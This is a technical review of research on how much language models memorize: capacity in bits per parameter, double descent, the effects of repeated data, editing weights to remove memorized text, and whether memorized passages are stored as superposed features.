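Comparing models trained with and without an example shows whether they memorized that example, but not how much a model can memorize in total. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this total for transformers similar to GPT. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, and double descent began when the training data contained more information than the model could hold.

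### Memorization measured in bits

A language model gives every text a probability p, and a standard compression method can use the model's predictions to encode the text in about −log₂ p bits. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes. Morris and colleagues count as memorized the bits that a trained model saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language:

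mem(x) = max(0, bits for x with the reference model − bits for x with the trained model)

This measure excludes text that a model can produce without memorizing it. The numbers from 1 to 1,000 take very few bits to encode under any good model, so a trained model that recites them saves almost no bits. The measure also captures partial memorization, which a recitation test records as a failure, because a model that has half learned a passage still saves some bits.

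For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on strings of random tokens. No string contains information about any other, so the best possible reference is a uniform guess, and every bit saved must come from storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeats the measurement with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704.

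Researchers find the capacity by training the same model on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of saved bits grows with the dataset and then levels off, and its highest value is the capacity. Morris and colleagues found 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. As in the toy network, training seems to limit capacity well before numerical precision does.

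### Why the estimates differ

When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 updates, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. This agrees well with the original result. The figure was still rising by a few percent with each doubling of training time, so it is better treated as a lower bound.

Capacity also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues froze the model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. An adapter with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when placed in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, but only 2.03 in the attention layers, which carry information between positions. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the network's output layer could not give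 any token a probability above about 2%. Adding a single trainable number that rescaled the outputs raised this to 3.23, so a low measurement can come from a bottleneck elsewhere in the network.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts from invented biographies instead of random strings and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not change this figure, but models that saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored about 1 bit per parameter.

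In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and searched for the narrowest network that could learn every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies found worse scaling because those studies tuned few training settings and trained on each fact too few times. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed grew faster than the number of facts.

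However, these parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which stores a separate list of trainable numbers for each token. The largest dataset contained about 700,000 bits, and the network that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside the table. That would be about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. The table had a row for every subject and object and made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets. Their experiments are good evidence that tuning matters, but they don't show that a parameter can hold much more than Morris and colleagues found.

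The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and several of their choices could have lowered the result:

- Each example had only one label to memorize, worth less than 7 bits.
- Weight decay was 1.0, and dropout switched off a random fifth of some activations during training, which makes finely tuned weights less useful.
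- Confident wrong answers could lower the score without limit, whereas the measure above stops at zero for each text.
- Training lasted at most 5,000 passes, or between 10,000 and 95,000 updates depending on the dataset.

Short training alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than fourfold. When Tan and colleagues cut training from 256,000 to 16,000 updates, their main readings fell by only 14 to 34%. Strong weight decay and dropout are more likely causes, but Song and Ye did not test how either affects capacity. They needed the figure only to compare their own models with one another.

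| Source | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, with all weights trainable | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, counting the embedding table | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts from invented biographies | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, with strong weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

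For models trained long enough and without strong regularization, 2 to 4 bits per parameter seems a reasonable range.

### When the training data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues also trained models of different sizes on datasets of increasing size and measured their loss on new data. Double descent began where the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, for both random strings and real text. Beyond that point, the models stored less about individual texts and generalized better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every text has to share information between texts, and so learns general patterns.

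The results on random strings cannot support that explanation, because random strings have no general patterns, so no model can predict unseen ones in fewer than 11 bits per token on average. Test loss can rise above 11 bits if a model makes confident wrong predictions, then fall back towards 11 as its predictions become less confident. The toy network's test loss similarly peaked just above its zero-output baseline. The experiments on real text are therefore the important ones for the link between capacity and generalization.

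The original abstract of *How much can language models memorize?* said that "grokking" begins when capacity fills up. Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a model fits its training data long before it does well on new data. The abstract of the version published in 2026 drops the word and says only that models begin to generalize.

### Capacity in the toy network

In the toy network, the switch to general features seemed to depend on how often each feature had appeared, and changing the weight decay did not shift it. This rule is more similar to the one for language models than it appears.

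Recording which features are active in a toy example takes about 114 bits. The two-dimensional network has 30,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could hold 108,000 bits, or about 950 examples. The team placed the start of the irregular range close to this, at 700 to 1,000 examples. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the 3.6 figure comes from transformers and the calculation leaves out the strengths of the features. In addition, Jermyn's networks became irregular at only about 100 examples.

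Jermyn found that the switch came after roughly the same number of appearances of each feature at different sparsities, but a limit set by capacity would have produced nearly the same pattern. If features become ten times as common, each example contains many more bits, so fewer examples fit. The calculation puts the capacity limit at 0.9 appearances of each feature when S = 0.999 and at 1.3 when S = 0.99.

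The number of appearances is harder to explain. The network switched to features after about ten appearances, or 10,000 examples, which contain about 1.1 million bits. Storing all those bits would take 38 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the network must have run out of room well before it switched.

The most plausible way to reconcile the two results is that running out of room to store every example and switching to general features are separate events. In the toy data, general features help so little that storing some examples can remain the better solution long after the network has run out of room for all of them. In text, grammar and common phrases help with almost every sentence, so a language model gains much more from general patterns, and the two events could happen close together. If the events are separate, that would also explain why weight decay did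 not move the switch in Jermyn's networks, although the rates tested may have been too low to affect capacity. Nobody appears to have measured both thresholds in the same network while varying how much the general patterns help.

Song and Ye show that training speed also matters. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number and found that some models generalized immediately, even though they had room to memorize the whole training set. To explain this, they compared how long a model of each size took to generalize with how long it took to memorize random labels containing the same amount of information.

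Memorization was slow when the data took up a large part of the model's capacity. The fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data to memorize it when it fills 10% of the capacity, and about 3,100 when it fills half. Smaller models therefore generalized faster than they memorized. Memorization took less time in larger models, and grokking began near the size at which memorizing and generalizing took equally long. The predicted size was about 48% too high on average, but the predictions ranked the ten primes tested almost perfectly. So a model with enough capacity to memorize its training data may still generalize first.

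### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Large language models usually train on far more text than they could store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that capacity is about 0.002 bits per token.

Even with an average this low, a model could recite a lot of text. Suppose a good model needs about three bits to encode an ordinary token, and therefore three bits per token to store a passage exactly. The US Constitution with its amendments is about 10,000 tokens long, so memorizing it would take about 30,000 bits, roughly a millionth of the model's capacity. If the model used all its capacity for recitation, it could store almost 10 billion tokens. That is about 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, but less than 0.1% of the training text.

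In practice, a model also needs capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it learns. The calculation shows that a model cannot memorize most of its training data word for word, but it does not show which passages the model memorizes. Among ordinary training texts, Morris and colleagues found the most memorization in those with rare words. Image classifiers likewise mostly memorized atypical images.

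### How repetition and corpus size affect what a model keeps

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues studied repetition by planting texts in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The texts included book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how often each text would appear, from 0 to 256 times, so differences between groups of texts with different counts can be attributed to the number of copies.

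The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter model's loss on a book passage predicted whether the model had trained on that passage. The model's training data contained 500 billion tokens, and the passages came from little-read books. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

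A passage that appeared once in the training data was almost indistinguishable from one that never appeared, even though the model had room to store it. All the planted texts, including every copy, came to about 80 million tokens, which at three bits each would take up less than 1% of the model's capacity.

With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. This matches the direction of Jermyn's rule for the toy network, in which the number of copies needed for memorization grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Larger models needed fewer copies.

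However, the cause may be different in language models. Wei and colleagues also trained models with the planted texts included during only one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained on them throughout. Models can evidently forget a text that is not repeated, and a larger corpus leaves longer gaps between copies. The toy networks were trained on every example at every update, so forgetting between copies played no part in Jermyn's results.

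The results also depend on how memorization is measured. Memorization showed up in the loss after fewer copies than it did in a test of exact recitation. Memorizing the answers to test questions did not reliably help the models answer similar ones. On one set of word puzzles, the models did worse on slightly altered versions of the planted questions than on questions they had never seen.

Tan and colleagues measured how repetition affects memorization. They planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, in the data used to fine-tune an adapter on a small language model, and trained for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. They also trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model produces itself. Trained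 this way, the adapter stored none of the numbers because the model never guessed one correctly.

### Why scaling studies show no bump

Studies of how language models improve with size generally find that test loss falls smoothly, possibly because of early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also points to the regularizing effect of training on random batches, and uses double descent as an example of a phenomenon that rarely matters in practice.

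The capacity measurements suggest a simpler reason, which is that the training sets are far too large for the models to memorize. A common recipe for efficient training uses 20 tokens per parameter. At three bits per token, that is 60 bits of text for each parameter, about 17 times what the parameter can hold. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the 15 trillion training tokens exceed its capacity more than 1,500 times over. By this estimate, a training set would have to be smaller than about 1.2 tokens per parameter to fit. Scaling studies also usually train on most of the text only once, which gives the model little chance to memorize it. The curves should therefore be smooth even if the threshold exists, so their smoothness is not evidence against it.

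Test loss can rise when language models train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for a model of fixed size, test loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose while training loss kept falling. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), models of different sizes trained on the same 1 billion tokens. Test loss began to rise after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after fewer than four for a model with 2 billion. The three smallest models, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in 64 passes.

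Capacity explains part of this pattern. At three bits per token, the dataset contains 3 billion bits, which would fit in a model with more than about 830 million parameters. Only the models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters had a higher loss after 32 passes than after one. But the loss of the 127-million-parameter model also rose eventually, although that model could hold only about 15% of the data. A model can thus begin to overfit without having room for its whole training set. In these curves, the loss falls and then rises, with no second fall.

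### Repeating a small part of the data

The first clear double descent in language models came from repeating only part of the training data. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes models trained on mostly unique text plus a small portion repeated many times. Test loss fell, rose and fell again, both as models grew and as training continued. The peak came when the models began to memorize the repeated portion. When half the data were repeated, the peak flattened into a long plateau.

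In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) revisited this question with training budgets closer to current practice. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but they ranged from a large pool repeated a few times to a small pool repeated many times. Pools between these extremes did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. For a model with 34 million parameters, it was about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times.

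At its peak, test loss was only 1.0 to 4.2% higher than for a model trained without repetition. But loss falls slowly with more computation, so even a small increase can cancel the benefit of a lot of computation. In the worst case, the 344-million-parameter model did no better than a model trained without repetition using two-thirds as much computation.

A middle range makes sense if memorization competes with general learning. The model can memorize a tiny pool using little of its capacity, and it sees a very large pool too few times to memorize much of it. A pool between these sizes is small enough to memorize but large enough that memorizing it interferes with general learning. The same competition occurred in Jermyn's toy network, where a repeated example took the place of a general feature.

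These peaks occur when the repeated text would fill only a small fraction of the model's capacity. At three bits per token, the worst pool for the larger model contains about 14 million bits, or about 1% of what the model could hold. For the smaller model, the figure is about 0.1%. The size of the most harmful pool also grew almost with the square of the number of parameters, while capacity grows linearly. The threshold that Morris and colleagues found for whole datasets therefore does not apply to a small repeated portion of a much larger corpus.

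Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression with duplicated examples. Their model used only some of the input's entries, while the correct answer depended on all of them. As in the earlier polynomial example, the part of the answer the model could not capture acted like noise, so fitting the duplicates closely worsened predictions on new data. This kind of peak therefore does not require a transformer or a network that stores examples in superposition.

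## Language models: how memorized text is held in the network

Measurements of capacity and test loss do not show how a language model stores a particular text. Results from the toy network suggest that the model could use the features Olah described. In their simplest form, these features recognize one exact run of tokens and predict the next token. Olah expected that attention would let the same feature predict later tokens too. In superposition, a very large number of these features would share the same neurons.

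### What would confirm the prediction

To confirm this, researchers would need to find a direction in a model's activations that is active on one memorized passage and on almost no other text. Removing that direction should stop the model from reproducing that passage but not others. The directions for different passages should also overlap and outnumber the layer's neurons. The prediction would be wrong if models used a separate neuron for each passage, or if they produced memorized text from general features alone.

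Language models seem unlikely to store each memorized passage in a separate neuron, because they appear to have too few neurons. Pythia 12B, a language model with public training data, has about 740,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers. If each one stored a different 32-token continuation, together they would hold about 24 million tokens. *Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, cites an estimate that language models memorize up to 1% of their training data, which would be up to 3 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. The comparison isn't conclusive, because this estimate counts every copy of a repeated passage and includes passages that a model can work out without having stored them.

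### More facts than neurons

In experiments from 2026, researchers trained one-layer transformers to match each pair of tokens to a randomly chosen label, and searched for the largest number of these facts that each design could learn perfectly. Adding a feed-forward layer raised this number by 60 to 373%, much more than any other component did. Most networks stored more facts when the researchers replaced attention with a sum of the two tokens' embeddings, probably because attention made training harder.

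The number of facts grew roughly with the square of the network's width, in line with the number of parameters. Doubling the width doubled the number of neurons but roughly quadrupled the number of facts, so these networks cannot have been using one neuron per fact.

The networks may not have stored each fact in its own direction. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, and one of their designs assigns each label a set of neurons. The sets overlap because there are more labels than neurons. When a pair of tokens has a certain label, all of that label's neurons are inactive, and the output layer picks the label whose neurons are inactive. This design shares neurons much as superposition does, but it assigns the sets to labels rather than individual facts. It held about a tenth as many facts as a trained network when 90% accuracy was required. The trained networks seemed to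 mark labels with active neurons instead of inactive ones, and nobody has yet worked out their full method.

Another design goes further. It needs one more neuron than there are tokens, and it can store a label for every possible pair. With 100 tokens, 101 neurons hold 10,000 facts. The first token of the pair selects one neuron and keeps the others off, and the second token sets that neuron's activation, a, to the number of the correct label. The extra neuron is always on. The output layer then gives label k the score

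2ka − k² = a² − (a − k)²

which is highest when k equals a. Two pairs with the same first token and the same label produce identical hidden vectors, so no direction in the hidden layer can belong to only one of them. The researchers doubted that training would ever find this design. But it shows that a network can store far more facts than it has neurons without a feature for each fact, so counting facts and neurons is not enough to establish that such features exist.

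### Passages that a model can work out

Dentan and colleagues count a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. They call a memorized passage guessed if it follows a counting or repeating template, or if its continuation overlaps heavily with the text before it. A model does not need a special feature to continue passages like these, such as a numbered list or a block of code in which each line repeats the last with one word changed.

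To test whether guessing uses a different mechanism, Dentan and colleagues recorded the attention weights of three Pythia models as they processed passages from their training data. They then trained small image-recognition networks to classify each passage from these weights as guessed, recalled or not memorized. They measured success by F1 score, which combines the share of a group's passages that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. The lowest score for any group was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% under an older scheme with four groups, which separated passages partly by their number of copies.

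This is good evidence that guessed passages look different inside the model, but part of the difference may come from how the guessed group is defined. The group is defined by repeated wording within a passage, and models tend to attend to repeated wording whether or not they have memorized the passage. Dentan and colleagues report that a significant proportion of the passages that models can recite are guesses, but they don't give an overall percentage.

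They also doubt that models memorize many passages after seeing them only a few times. Earlier, Huang, Yang and Potts found that most passages that seemed to fit this description had near-copies in the training data or followed a template. Huang and colleagues also proposed that certain tokens at the start of a memorized passage trigger a few of the later ones, and that the model fills in the rest with its ordinary language ability. Such a model stores something specific to the passage, but much less than the full sequence of tokens.

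A more basic problem with recitation tests is that their results can change when the test is repeated. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, took their passages from a published list of texts that Pythia models had recited exactly. When they repeated the test, the models failed to recite about 10 to 20% of these passages exactly. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

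### Where training writes the text

Eichin and colleagues compared passages that Pythia models had memorized with passages they had not. In each group, half the passages had more than five copies in the training data and half had five or fewer. They left out code and repeating templates, which removes many of the guesses. For saved versions of each model throughout training, they simulated an update and calculated how each part of it would change the loss on a passage:

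change in loss = −|Φ| |u| cos θ

Here u is the part of the update that comes from one source, such as a copy of the passage or the rest of the training data. Φ is the direction in which the passage's loss rises fastest, averaged over the update, and θ is the angle between u and Φ. The sign is negative because training subtracts u from the weights. Subtracting u therefore helps the model predict the passage if the cosine is positive and makes the model forget it if the cosine is negative.

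In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with many copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with few copies, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorize. The rest of the training data worked against the memorized passages with many copies but had little effect on those with few. This fits the earlier finding that models forget planted texts once the texts stop appearing. The weak effect on passages with few copies may explain how they can stay memorized. Near-copies could also explain this, since Eichin and colleagues grouped passages by their number of copies and not by how many similar texts existed.

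The model began to learn these passages very early. By update 10,000, it predicted more than 80% of their tokens correctly, while it was still learning basic grammar.

Eichin and colleagues found that memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, especially the feed-forward layers, and that the updates from training on those passages helped most there. Dentan and colleagues found the clearest signs of recall in the last layers, where attention mostly linked neighbouring tokens. Guessed passages stood out in the early layers, around the sixth of 36. These results are compatible because Eichin and colleagues measured where training changes the weights, while Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention. A model could recognize a passage in its early layers and determine the exact wording in its last ones. Neither group looked for a separate direction for each passage.

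### Removing memorized text

A small change to the weights can stop a model from reciting memorized text. Eichin and colleagues ranked all parameters except the input embeddings by how much they had helped the model learn the memorized passages, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing about one parameter in 50,000 stopped the billion-parameter model from reciting any of the memorized passages in the sample, and changed the loss on other passages by less than 0.1.

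Most of these parameters were in the attention layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (one of several units working in parallel in an attention layer) was enough. If one head is necessary for every passage, it is more likely to be part of a shared mechanism for recall than where the model stores the text. The trigger neurons in Stable Diffusion posed a similar problem.

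In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorized text from the rest of what the weights store. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight moves away from its trained value. For a single memorized example, some directions in the weights are very sharply curved because a small change destroys the exact recall. But each memorized example depends on different directions, so these directions look flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Suppose a general direction matters for every token, while a direction for one passage matters for one token in a million. Even if the loss on that token is 1,000 times as sensitive to the passage's direction as to the general one, the passage's direction has only a thousandth of the general direction's average curvature.

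Merullo and colleagues applied this to the language model OLMo 2 7B. They wrote each weight matrix W in the feed-forward layers as a sum of components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The vⱼ are the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, with strength μⱼ. The uᵢ are the main directions of the gradients at its output, with strength λᵢ. The average curvature of a component is roughly λᵢμⱼ. In three of the later layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The table shows how often the model then recited 48-token continuations from its training data and the last eight tokens of famous quotations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

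| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Parameters removed by training on known memorized passages | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Removing low-curvature components worked on quotations that were not used to choose the edit, while the method trained on known passages transferred much less well. However, removing the smallest singular values of the weights did about as well as using curvature on this model, though it was less effective on quotations in a smaller model.

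The edit also damaged some other abilities. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original score on tests of logical reasoning, 74 to 86% on questions that required recalling facts, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on company chief executives.

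Low-curvature components therefore seem to hold many things that a model uses rarely or that require precision, including memorized text. One would expect to find passage-specific features among them, but Merullo and colleagues removed these components in bulk and did not match any of them to individual passages. Their method also could not have detected superposition directly, because features in superposition overlap and the method's components are at right angles to one another by construction.

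### Exceptions that depend on the rule

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the correct one for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the correct one for 66.5%. The network had evidently kept much of what it needed to classify the images correctly while it was giving the memorized labels.

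Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same in small transformers and examined how the correct and memorized answers interact. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. By update 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for almost all the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen the right answers to them. It memorized the wrong answers later. Even after that, a provisional answer read from the third of its four layers had the correct digit for about half of these sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. The last layer replaced the correct digit with the memorized one almost every time.

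Another network answered two-step questions, such as who the boss of Adam's neighbour is. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the neighbour from its activations, it also became worse at giving the wrong answers it had memorized, although a network that had simply stored those answers would not need to identify the neighbour. They estimated that about 95% of the connections the network needed for unseen questions also helped to produce the memorized answers.

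Du and colleagues then tested whether the networks used a strict lookup, which should fail when part of the question is missing. They disabled attention heads that carried particular parts of the question to the answer. This generally weakened memorized answers less than correct answers to unseen questions, so the networks could still recall an answer from incomplete information. The hand-built polygon can fail when a single feature is missing. The result is evidence against a feature that requires one exact pattern, as in Olah's simplest version, but superposition does not require this.

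The addition network stored some of its exceptions by altering neurons that already had a general role. One neuron was strongly active when a sum lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. When the network memorized this wrong answer, the neuron's activation for the sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its broad pattern for other sums stayed much the same. When Du and colleagues replaced the activations in the feed-forward layers with those from before memorization, the network stopped giving most of the wrong answers and got every unseen sum right.

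This comes close to the prediction because the network uses the same neurons for both the rule and its exceptions. It had about 2,000 wrong answers to store and only 256 numbers to carry information at each position. If each answer had its own direction there, the directions would have to overlap. Du and colleagues did not check for overlapping directions, but one could do so by subtracting the earlier activations from the later ones for each wrong sum and comparing the results. Even if this test found them, ordinary text might be stored differently, because the model doesn't have to override a rule to memorize a poem or a licence agreement.

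### Counting features as a network generalizes

If a memorizing network has a feature for each example, it should use more features than one that has learned a rule. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a way to count them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to feature i. The effective number of features is

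F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models where the amount of superposition was known, this measure correlated with the true values at 0.94.

They then tracked F in a small network learning addition modulo 53. The network first memorized its training examples. F dropped sharply at about epoch 60, when the network began to generalize to unseen sums. Bereska and colleagues interpret this drop as a change from many superposed features that store individual answers to a compact set that represents the rule.

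The drop is what we would expect from the toy model, but Bereska and colleagues call the result preliminary and did not match the features to individual sums. A memorizing network could also use many features that each serve several examples. The same method would not be sensitive to memorized passages in a language model. If 1,000 passage-specific features together made up a millionth of the total activation, they would raise F by only about 0.001%.

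### Whether neurons have one main job

Several studies from 2026 challenge the assumption that language models pack unrelated features into the same neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. For example, Cammarata attributes the apparently arbitrary mixtures of features in an old image classifier mainly to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

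The evidence most relevant to stored facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not just what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

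One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, although the two uses seem unrelated if one looks only at the prompts. A model could similarly recall a memorized passage by combining many reusable parts, without a feature that exists only for that passage.

These findings make it less likely that neurons often combine unrelated concepts, but very rare uses could easily go undetected. Suppose a neuron helps to recall 1,000 passages, each appearing once in a billion tokens. It then plays that role on one token in a million, so a sample of 10,000 tokens has only a 1% chance of including a case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, also reports neurons with several roles, including one that mainly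 concerns Colorado but has a rare second role for tornadoes.

Tests based on average loss have the same weakness. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in parts of one language model, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. But recited passages make up so little of ordinary text that a model could become unable to recite any of them and its average loss would rise even less. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the number grew about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

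In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors argues that it has a greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, features for memorized passages might overlap in the residual stream even though the neurons that write to it have clear individual roles.

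### Features for a single text

The most direct way to look for these features would be to use sparse autoencoders or transcoders, the latter being similar tools that approximate a whole feed-forward layer. No published study appears to report a feature from either tool that is specific to one memorized passage and necessary for reciting it.

Their absence is weak evidence against the prediction because the usual training data for these tools would rarely include the right passages. Suppose researchers train an autoencoder on a billion tokens chosen at random from a model's 15 trillion training tokens. A passage with 1,000 copies in the full data would appear in the sample about 0.07 times on average, so the autoencoder would probably not be trained on it.

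Training the autoencoder on memorized passages would solve this problem, but with enough features, the autoencoder could assign one to each passage in its training data, whether or not the language model had memorized it. Researchers would need to compare the results with those for similar passages the language model cannot recite. They would also need to remove each feature and check that the model can no longer recite the corresponding passage but can still recite the others.

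Until someone does this, it remains an assumption that language models hold sequence-specific features in superposition. The experiments with arithmetic and random facts support the weaker inference that networks store many memories in shared neurons, but they do not show that each memory has its own direction. Researchers have directly observed such directions only in toy networks.
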